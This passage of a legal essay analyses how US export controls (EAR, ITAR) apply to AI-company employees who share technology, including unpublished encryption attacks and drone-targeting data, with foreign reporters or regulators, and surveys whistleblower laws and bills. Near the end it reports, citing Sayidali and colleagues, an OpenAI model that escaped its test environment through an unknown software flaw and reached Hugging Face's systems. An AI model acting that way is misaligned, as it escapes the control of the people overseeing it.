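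The entry also excludes "vulnerability disclosure", which the EAR defines as communicating a flaw to the people or organisations responsible for fixing it, or for coordinating the fix, in order to resolve it. If the program's maker is in Munich, the employee can send its engineers a full technical account. Mayer Brown (2022) points out that the exclusion applies whether or not the recipient is a government body, because it is part of the entry, not a condition of the licence exception.

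The exclusion depends on the recipient's responsibility for the repair as well as the sender's purpose, and a newspaper does not fix software. A front-page story may well be the fastest way to get a flaw fixed, but that argument addresses only the employee's purpose. The employee could instead send the details to the maker and tell the reporter only that the flaw is serious and that the maker knows about it.

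The exclusion exists because security researchers objected to an earlier draft. In the Federal Register (2015), BIS proposed controls that would have counted "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities" of computers as technology for intrusion software. The government then renegotiated the text with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of countries that agrees on common export controls for arms and dual-use goods, instead of amending the proposal. The members released the revised text, with the exclusion, in December 2017, according to the 2021 rule published by GovInfo.

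### Submitting a manuscript to a foreign editor

When a listed technology does need a licence, the source's best defence may be that they were publishing it. Paragraph (a)(5) of eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* treats unclassified technology as published, and therefore outside the EAR, when someone submits a manuscript, dataset, formula, algorithm "or some other representation of knowledge" to domestic or foreign editors of journals, magazines, newspapers or trade publications. That person must intend the information to become public if it is accepted.

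The protection begins when an article is submitted, so an employee who sends one about the flaw to a London newspaper has not exported controlled technology, even if the newspaper rejects it. An earlier, narrower version of the rule, which the online law library Chan Robles reproduces, covered papers sent to journal editors and reviewers and to conference organisers, but did not mention newspapers.

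BIS probably wrote the provision for people who write articles, not people who leak documents. Suppose the employee meets the Iranian reporter and gives her a 40-page technical memo about the flaw so that she can understand the story and check it with an expert, but asks her not to print any of it. The provision probably does not protect this disclosure, because it requires an intention to publish the information submitted. The article will become public, but the employee has asked the reporter to keep the memo secret.

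If the employee instead tells her to publish the whole memo, the argument is much stronger, even if her editors later decide to print only two paragraphs. The case is harder if the source hands over all 40 pages but expects the paper to use only those two paragraphs. Read strictly, the provision then covers only the two paragraphs. The rule therefore favours a source who wants everything published over one who asks the reporter to be careful with the memo, and nobody has fixed this flaw.

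The recipient is also a problem, because the rule mentions editors and reviewers but not reporters. A court might accept that the rule covers a staff reporter who collects material for her editors, particularly since the words "such as" show that the list of ways to publish is not exhaustive. It is harder to argue that the rule covers a freelancer who has no commission and may never write the story.

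#### When the owner has not consented

The employee's company has not agreed to publish anything. A prosecutor could argue that the manuscript provision protects only people who are entitled to publish, and an old set of official answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) offers some support for this. According to those answers, a researcher could send a paper to a foreign journal without a licence unless an employer had restricted its publication.

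But that answer referred to the section on fundamental research, which excludes research under publication restrictions. The section on published information has no such condition. It covers information that the public can get and pass on, and it does not mention the owner. On the text alone, the employee seems to have the better argument, though no court appears to have ruled on it.

The same reasoning applies after a leak. If a newspaper prints the company's training method without permission, the printed part is available to everyone, so another employee can explain it to a foreign friend without exporting anything controlled. The other 38 pages of the memo, which only the newsroom has seen, are still unpublished.

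It also means that a leak can be lawful under the EAR because it is public. The answers in the Code of Federal Regulations exclude technology "made public by the transaction in question", so an employee probably needs no licence to post the memo on an open website, even if readers in Tehran can download it, but may need one to show it privately to a single Iranian reporter.

### The unpublished weakness in encryption

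The fifth disclosure closely resembles a real case. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect the new federal standards for encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Three days before the announcement, US agencies had said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

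Suppose an employee who has seen the findings explains one of them to the British reporter in enough detail for a specialist to use it. Commerce's encryption entries also cover code-breaking. In a 2016 rule, BIS gave systems for defeating encryption their own entry, ECCN 5A004 (Federal Register, 2016). A related entry, 5E002, covers the technology required to develop such systems or software that does the same work. A new method of attack is what makes a code-breaking program work, so the explanation probably falls under 5E002.

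The employee could answer that a mathematical weakness is still a long way from a code-breaking system. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. That helps the defence a little. But "development" under the EAR includes design research, long before anything works, and the government could easily find experts to say that any design would start with the method.

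The exceptions that help with the software flaw do not help here. BIS keeps encryption items separate from the "cybersecurity items" that ACE covers, and the exclusion for vulnerability disclosure applies only to the intrusion-software entries. Even a private report to a foreign company whose products use the weak encryption would need some other authorization. License Exception ENC, the main exception for encryption, lets an American company share such technology with most of its own foreign staff for internal use, but that does not cover a British newspaper reporter. The rest of the exception fits a leak poorly because it is mostly for companies developing and selling products.

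The remaining option is the manuscript provision, which would give an employee a real defence under the EAR if they wrote up the attack and sent it to a London newspaper for publication. But publication would also show criminals and intelligence services how the attack works. An employee who only explained the attack privately, to convince the reporter that it was serious, would have almost no defence. Code that carries out the attack would be even harder to release lawfully, because making encryption software public does not by itself take it outside the EAR.

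#### How publication changes the answer

What an insider may tell a foreign reporter depends heavily on whether the findings have been published. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two other attacks, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anyone may explain the published details to any reporter in the world. The December findings came from similar work, but the researchers cannot rely on the exclusion for fundamental research while the companies withhold the results for security reasons.

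An insider can still tell the press a good deal without disclosing any technology. By December 7, reporters had learned from unnamed sources that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, had asked the companies to pause this research, and roughly when they had done so. Anthropic's research had been on hold since October and Google's had effectively stopped in November, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. None of this would help anyone break a cipher. The two companies also chose not to publish exact dates of discovery. An employee who revealed those dates might breach a confidentiality agreement but would not be exporting technology.

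The rules may soon be tighter. Reuters reported that the NSA was considering security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive cryptography work, and a first look at significant findings. It could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, notes that a clearance rule could shut foreign researchers out of work they had written themselves. The EAR do not go that far. A Canadian mathematician in San Francisco who discovers a weakness alone has received nothing from anyone, so there has been no release to her, though she would be exporting the discovery if she emailed it to a reporter in Toronto. (Canada is the one destination for which that email might need no licence.)

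The manuscript provision covers only unclassified technology, so it would no longer apply if the government classified the findings. The published accounts do not say that the government has classified them.

### Performance data for the targeting model

The sixth disclosure is about a model that finds targets for a military drone. As with the camera pod, the employee can probably tell any reporter that the model often misidentifies vehicles and that managers knew, but a detailed table of its error rates is very likely technical data.

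Giving the table to the British reporter requires the State Department's approval. An exemption introduced in 2024 for defence trade with Britain and Australia covers only approved participants, and a newspaper is unlikely to be one. The department's policy is to refuse licences for Iran, so the insider could not realistically get approval to give the table to the Iranian reporter.

The ITAR contain no equivalent of the manuscript provision. Their definition of the public domain, in CustomsMobile's *§ 120.34*, covers information that "is published" through listed channels, which do not include sending an article to an editor. An employee who sends the table to a London newspaper for publication has therefore exported technical data when it arrives, whatever the newspaper later prints.

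It is less clear whether the table enters the public domain once the newspaper has printed it. The regulation lists newsstands and unrestricted subscriptions without the approval requirement it applies to general public release, so one can reasonably argue that a printed newspaper counts. A website is more doubtful because the regulation does not name websites, although University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* includes those open to everyone in its summary for staff. The State Department has long held that unapproved releases do not count.

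The employee's remaining defence is constitutional. A leak to a newspaper falls between Bernstein's plan to publish a program and Chi Mak's attempt to smuggle documents to China, because the employee hands the table over in private, like Mak, but does so to inform the public. A court would probably take this defence more seriously for a page of test results that proves officials lied than for a complete engineering file, but the employee would get a ruling only after being charged.

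### When the journalist is American

Telling the American reporter in New York is not an export under either set of rules, even if the employee gives her the encryption attack or the targeting data. The nationality of the reporter's newspaper makes little difference as long as she is the only person who sees the material. A foreign newspaper can itself be a foreign person, but a prosecutor would have a weak argument that giving the reporter a file amounts to giving it to the newspaper, because nobody foreign has inspected it yet.

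The case against the employee becomes much stronger if the reporter says she will send everything to her editors in London that evening. Forwarding the targeting data would be an unlicensed export by the reporter, and an employee who gave it to her for that purpose could be liable for causing or aiding it. Forwarding the architecture or the weights would not be an unlawful export, because the employee could legally have sent those to London directly.

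How the newspaper receives material also matters. Many newspapers run a secure website for anonymous tips. If the server is in London and the staff there can decrypt what arrives, uploading the targeting data is an export, even if the American reporter asked for it. An encrypted message that only she can open, on a phone in New York, does not raise the same problem.

### Morison and the absence of export prosecutions

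The best-known American prosecution over a leak to a foreign publication did not use export law. Samuel Loring Morison was a civilian analyst in US naval intelligence who worked part time for Jane's, a British publisher of military reference books. In 1984 he sent its new magazine, *Jane's Defence Weekly*, three secret satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction, after cutting off their classification markings. The magazine printed the photographs.

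Prosecutors charged Morison under the Espionage Act and the law against stealing government property. A jury convicted him in 1985, and the judge sentenced him to two years in prison. The Fourth Circuit upheld the conviction in 1988 in *United States v. Morison*. It held that the Espionage Act covered someone who gave defence secrets to the press, rejecting his argument that the Act applied only to spies who secretly help foreign governments.

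The government might have been able to treat the same act as an export, because the photographs went from the United States to London and showed what an American satellite could see. But it had little reason to bring an export charge, which would have required proof that the photographs were technical data and that Morison had willfully broken export law. For the other charges, prosecutors already had evidence that he was a government employee, that the photographs were secret and that their markings were missing.

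No American export prosecution appears to have rested on a disclosure to a journalist. The closest cases in subject, over encryption software and gun files, concerned people who wanted to publish the material themselves. Several reasons probably explain the gap:

- The most damaging leaks have usually involved classified information, for which the Espionage Act is the obvious charge.
- Leaks usually go to American reporters at American outlets, so at first there is no export.
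- What reporters want is mostly evidence of what people did, and that is seldom technology.
- A trial would invite the courts to decide whether licensing a disclosure to the press is constitutional, which the government has avoided for decades.
- Willfulness is hard to prove against someone who thought of the act as leaking and had never considered that it might be exporting.

None of these would reliably protect the AI employee. Morison's photographs belonged to the government, but an AI company's files usually do not, so the theft charge he faced would rarely fit. The Espionage Act covers information about the national defence, which might include the targeting data and perhaps the encryption attack, but is very unlikely to include an ordinary commercial product. For unclassified, privately held secrets, prosecutors would have to rely on trade secret law or export law. AI companies now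 hold an unusual number of such secrets, and the first export case over a press leak could well involve one of these companies.

### The reporter's own exposure

Export law can apply to a foreign journalist as well as to the source or an American who forwards a file abroad. The British reporter could violate the EAR by passing the unpublished encryption attack to an Iranian colleague in London, because the rules still cover controlled technology after it leaves the United States. Storing or using material while knowing it was exported illegally can also be a violation.

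Publishing the disclosure is safer. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a public issue, because he had obtained the recording lawfully and had no part in making it. A reporter who receives a memo unasked and publishes the parts of public concern can rely on that reasoning. A reporter who tells the employee which files to copy, or who distributes the model weights worldwide without writing about them, has a much weaker claim. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring with a source to obtain and disclose defence secrets. His case was also brought under the Espionage Act.

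American prosecutors would also find it hard to reach a reporter in London without extradition, but they could more easily reach the reporters in Washington and New York. In 2025 the Justice Department withdrew rules that had largely stopped prosecutors from demanding journalists' records to identify a source, so a reporter's messages could become evidence that the employee knew where the file was going.

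## Reporting wrongdoing without exporting: lawful channels and their limits

An employee can usually report wrongdoing at an AI company without triggering export law by telling an American official or lawyer in the United States, even if the information is controlled. The employee who needed State Department approval to show a reporter in London the table of the targeting model's error rates could give it to an inspector general, a member of Congress or the employee's own lawyer without exporting it, as long as the recipient is a US person and the table stays in the country.

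### Foreign staff and foreign servers

A senator's AI adviser might be a visiting fellow from France. Showing her the table would count as an export to France, even in a Senate office. If the employee gave the table to the senator without knowing about the fellow, the senator's office would be mainly responsible for the release. An employee who knew the fellow would read it could be liable for causing an unlicensed export.

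Sending files to a law firm raises the same problem, because many firms employ lawyers on work visas. Neither set of rules has a general exception for seeking legal advice. Attorney-client privilege limits who can force a lawyer to reveal a conversation, but doesn't affect whether the conversation was an export. Before sending an export-controlled file, the employee should tell the firm that it is controlled and ask that only US persons open it.

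A firm might also keep its documents on a server in Dublin. The EAR, like the ITAR, have a provision for end-to-end encrypted files, but many ordinary email and cloud services do not qualify because the provider can decrypt the files.

Sending a file to American officials abroad, such as at the embassy in London, is an export under the EAR, but an exception usually covers it. License Exception GOV, in eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, allows exports to a US government agency solely for its official use. It also covers contractors who give an agency administrative, managerial, scientific or technical support in a government building or under a government employee's direct supervision. The law firm Centre Law Group notes that the exception also applies to deemed exports, so it may help if an agency's contractor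 is a foreign citizen. Whether it covers the senator's French fellow is less clear, because its definition of a government agency does not expressly mention Congress. The ITAR have a separate exemption for US agencies, with its own conditions.

### Telling a foreign regulator

The EU AI Office enforces European rules on general-purpose AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute tests models for the British government. Sending technology to either one is an export, but most safety complaints need no licence, for the same reasons that apply when sending them to a foreign reporter.

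For technology on Commerce's list, the two bodies may get different treatment. License Exception GOV also allows exports of many listed items to agencies of "cooperating governments" for official use. That term covers the national governments of countries in one of the EAR's country groups, plus those of Singapore and Taiwan. Britain is in that group, so the UK institute, which is part of a government department, should qualify.

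The EU AI Office probably does not qualify for the licence exception for cooperating governments. An intergovernmental organisation qualifies only if all its members are cooperating governments, and the regulation lists the EU's aviation safety agency as an example of one that does not. Cyprus, for instance, is an EU member but is not in the required country group. An employee could therefore be free to send listed chip-design information to a federal regulator in Germany but need a licence, or another exception, to send it to the AI Office in Brussels.

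The exception for cooperating governments excludes cybersecurity items and many encryption items, including the unpublished attack on encryption. License Exception ACE should cover disclosing the software flaw to a British agency as well as to a British reporter. But disclosing the encryption attack probably requires a licence, and disclosing the military targeting data requires the State Department's approval or an ITAR exemption.

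The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people from liability for a report if they follow its conditions, and the EU AI Act applies the directive to reports of AI Act violations. That protection would bind a German court but not an American one, so the employee could still be prosecuted in the United States.

It is safer to report to an American agency and let it decide whether to warn its foreign counterpart. License Exception GOV does not apply when an agency merely forwards a file for a private person, such as the employee, but the agency can share information under an authorised government programme of its own.

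### Protection from being fired and immunity from prosecution

Whistleblower laws mostly restrict employers. They may get a fired employee's job back, but they do not stop the government from prosecuting the employee. Immunity stops a prosecution only for the offences it covers. None of the laws and bills in this table excuses an unlicensed export.

| Law | What the report must be about | Who may receive it | Protection |
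|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A catastrophic risk from a frontier model, or a violation of the Act | The state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people in the company | Against retaliation, for employees who handle critical safety risks |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | A violation of federal law involving AI, a poor response to a serious danger, or a security lapse | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors and people at the company who can address the problem | Against retaliation, for employees and independent contractors |
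| 10 U.S.C. § 4701 | Illegality, gross waste, gross mismanagement or abuse of authority on a Defense Department contract, or a serious danger to public health or safety | Congress, inspectors general, GAO, contract officials, law enforcement, courts and responsible company managers | Against retaliation, for employees of contractors and grantees |
| 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b) | A suspected violation of law | Federal, state and local officials or a lawyer, in confidence, or a court under seal | Immunity from trade secret liability |

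#### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticizes the law mainly for its high threshold, which requires a danger that threatens more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed who could use the law. An engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety may have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which requires a suspected violation of law.

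A draft federal bill described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) might suspend parts of SB 53, depending on the bill's final wording. Even if SB 53 stays fully in force, it is a state law and cannot excuse a federal crime.

#### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would bar retaliation "because of any lawful act done by the covered individual" in making a protected report. If an employee sent a controlled file to a regulator in Brussels without a required export licence, the company could argue that the act was not lawful and that the bill therefore did not protect the report.

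The bill's list of recipients includes "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", without specifying that it must be American. An employee might argue that this includes the EU AI Office, but relying on that argument would be unwise. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) recommend adding even American state regulators to the list, which suggests they do not think the current wording clearly covers those regulators.

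Their analysis identifies other gaps that matter for export control. The bill does not expressly protect an employee who refuses an order to break the law, such as an engineer whose manager tells her to email listed technology abroad without a licence. It also does not protect immigration status, and a worker on an H-1B visa who loses a job generally has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. The bill leaves out many outside evaluators, who work for a testing organisation instead of the AI company, and it does not protect disclosures to the public.

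Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists it as still in committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Neither version appears to have become law by early December 2026.

#### Defense contractors

An employee of the company that makes the camera pod's targeting model could report wrongdoing under 10 U.S.C. § 4701 now. The text published by GovInfo lets the employee report to Congress, inspectors general and the Pentagon officials who oversee the contract. An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to an inspector general, and the agency can order the contractor to reinstate the employee with back pay. If the agency denies relief or takes too long, the employee can sue.

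The law does not cover employees of intelligence agency contractors when they disclose information about an agency's activities or information they discovered while working for an agency. An AI researcher who learned of a problem while working on an NSA contract would therefore need another channel.

In May 2026 the Senate passed S. 4631 (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would remove that exclusion and protect people who refuse orders to break laws related to their contracts. The U.S. Code's copy of the statute, *Contractor employees*, did not include these changes when last checked on November 11, 2026.

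The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may also protect employees of publicly traded AI companies who report securities violations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Those violations could include misleading investors about export compliance, but not every safety problem would qualify.

#### The trade secret immunity

Section 1833(b) gives immunity from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade secret law. It protects an engineer who confidentially gives the FBI an unreleased model's training records solely to report a suspected crime. It would not protect the same disclosure to a British agency, because the statute covers disclosures to American officials but not foreign ones. It also does not cover a warning about a danger that breaks no law.

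The immunity also covers only trade secret liability. The same section does not authorise acts "otherwise prohibited by law", apart from what it expressly permits, so an unlicensed export remains illegal even if its purpose was to report a crime.

### Rewards for reporting export violations

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill before Congress, would reward insiders who report export violations to the Commerce Department. The bill is mainly a response to the smuggling of AI chips into China, but it would cover any violation of ECRA or the EAR, including an illegal release of technology to a foreign colleague. It would not cover ITAR violations.

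Under the text that the U.S. Senate (2026) considered on May 20, a whistleblower whose original information led to a fine could receive 10 to 30 percent of the amount collected. For a civil fine of $374,474, that would be about $37,000 to $112,000. Noncitizens could receive awards, and people could report anonymously through a lawyer, although Commerce could require them to identify themselves before it paid them. Commerce would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and open an investigation if it was.

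The bill generally denies awards for information obtained by breaking federal or state criminal law, or through certain compliance and audit jobs. Its exceptions include one for a person who told the company's compliance chief or their own supervisor at least 120 days earlier. Read literally, these exceptions apply even to someone who obtained the information illegally. That person might get an award, but the bill would not give them immunity. Like the AI whistleblower bill, it protects against retaliation only for "a lawful act".

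The scheme could also work against people who leak for safety reasons. If an employee without a licence explained an unpublished exploit to the Iranian reporter in Washington, a colleague who reported the conversation could earn part of the fine.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) supports the bill. Its *Issue Brief* argues that Commerce needs help enforcing its controls and that the fines would probably pay for the programme. It cites the Securities and Exchange Commission's reward scheme, which helped generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade. That record suggests rewards can produce useful tips, but illegal securities trades usually leave financial records, whereas a deemed export may be an undocumented conversation.

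The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026), after a House committee approved a companion bill in April (Congress Docket, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). It was pending in the House in June (whistleblower.law, *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap*, 2026) and does not appear to have become law by early December. Congress has already authorised a Treasury programme to reward tips about sanctions violations, and this may help someone whose information concerns both sanctions and exports.

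### When the company reports first

When a company reports its own violation in the hope of leniency, both Commerce's and State's rules call for it to identify the individuals involved. This gives the company a reason to describe the violation as one employee's misconduct, even if its own poor controls made the violation easy.

Suppose a manager labels the fine-tuned weights in the camera pod's shared folder EAR99, and an engineer relies on that label when she lets her Polish colleague open them. The company might report only that the engineer "provided unauthorised access". She would need the manager's message to show that she had acted in good faith. The lawyers who interview her represent the company, so she may need her own.

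Employees can also disclose their own violations. Commerce treats a voluntary disclosure as a reason for leniency, but can still refer the case to the Justice Department. The disclosure may not count as voluntary if officials have already learned the same facts from another source and opened an investigation, so an employee whose company reports first can lose the benefit. An employee's report about the company counts as the company's own disclosure only if senior management authorised it.

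### Is there a public-interest defence?

Neither ECRA nor the Arms Export Control Act has a public-interest defence. A person who makes an export knowing that it is illegal acts willfully, even if the purpose is to prevent a disaster. A good motive may still persuade a prosecutor not to bring charges or a judge to give a shorter sentence.

The closest general defence is necessity, which can excuse a crime committed to prevent a greater and imminent harm. In *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), the Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal courts could recognise this defence when a statute does not provide it. Even if they can, defendants must show that they had no reasonable legal alternative. An employee who could have contacted an inspector general or a congressional committee would struggle to show that.

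Canada's official-secrets law offers a narrow model. It gives certain people permanently bound to secrecy a defence if their disclosure reveals a crime by someone acting for the government and the public interest in disclosure outweighs the interest in secrecy. They must have tried official channels first, unless they had to act to prevent death or serious injury. Congress could adapt this defence for export control, but would need to extend it to dangers created by private companies.

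#### The case for a defence or safe harbour

The main argument for changing the law is that the people who can best assess a danger may be foreign. Some of the strongest AI safety researchers are not Americans, and foreign agencies also test models. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment by exploiting an unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who wanted to explain such an escape to British testers would first have to work out whether the explanation included listed exploit technology and which exception might cover it, which could delay a useful warning in an emergency.

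American channels may also be inadequate if the government is involved in the wrongdoing or has shown no interest in a danger. Because the proposed whistleblower protections depend on a "lawful act", an employee who commits a technical export violation could lose protection for an otherwise responsible report. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, supports the AI whistleblower bill because insiders may be the first to recognise a problem. Fear of an export charge gives them another reason not to report it.

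#### The case against

A foreign intelligence service could tell a recruited employee to describe the theft as a safety disclosure. Prosecutors would then have to dispute the employee's motive, perhaps using secret evidence they would rather not reveal in court. Congress could make the defendant prove the defence, but a later conviction would not recover model weights that had already reached a hostile government.

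Even an honest employee can misjudge what a foreign recipient will do with a file or how well the recipient will protect it. The availability of American reporting channels is a strong argument against excusing people who export files without ever trying those channels.

A broad public-interest defence therefore looks too risky, but the case for a narrow safe harbour is stronger. BIS could create one for EAR technology by adding a licence exception, without waiting for Congress. The exception could let employees give test results and explanations of serious dangers to named safety agencies in allied countries through a secure channel. It could exclude model weights, working exploits and instructions for building weapons, which a regulator rarely needs in order to understand a warning. The State Department would have to make a matching change for military data.

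The safe harbour would also have to cover the agency's staff. If the UK institute shared listed technology with an employee who was a citizen of neither Britain nor the United States, that could be a deemed reexport needing its own authorisation. An exception that named only the institute might therefore leave some of its experts legally unable to read the warning.
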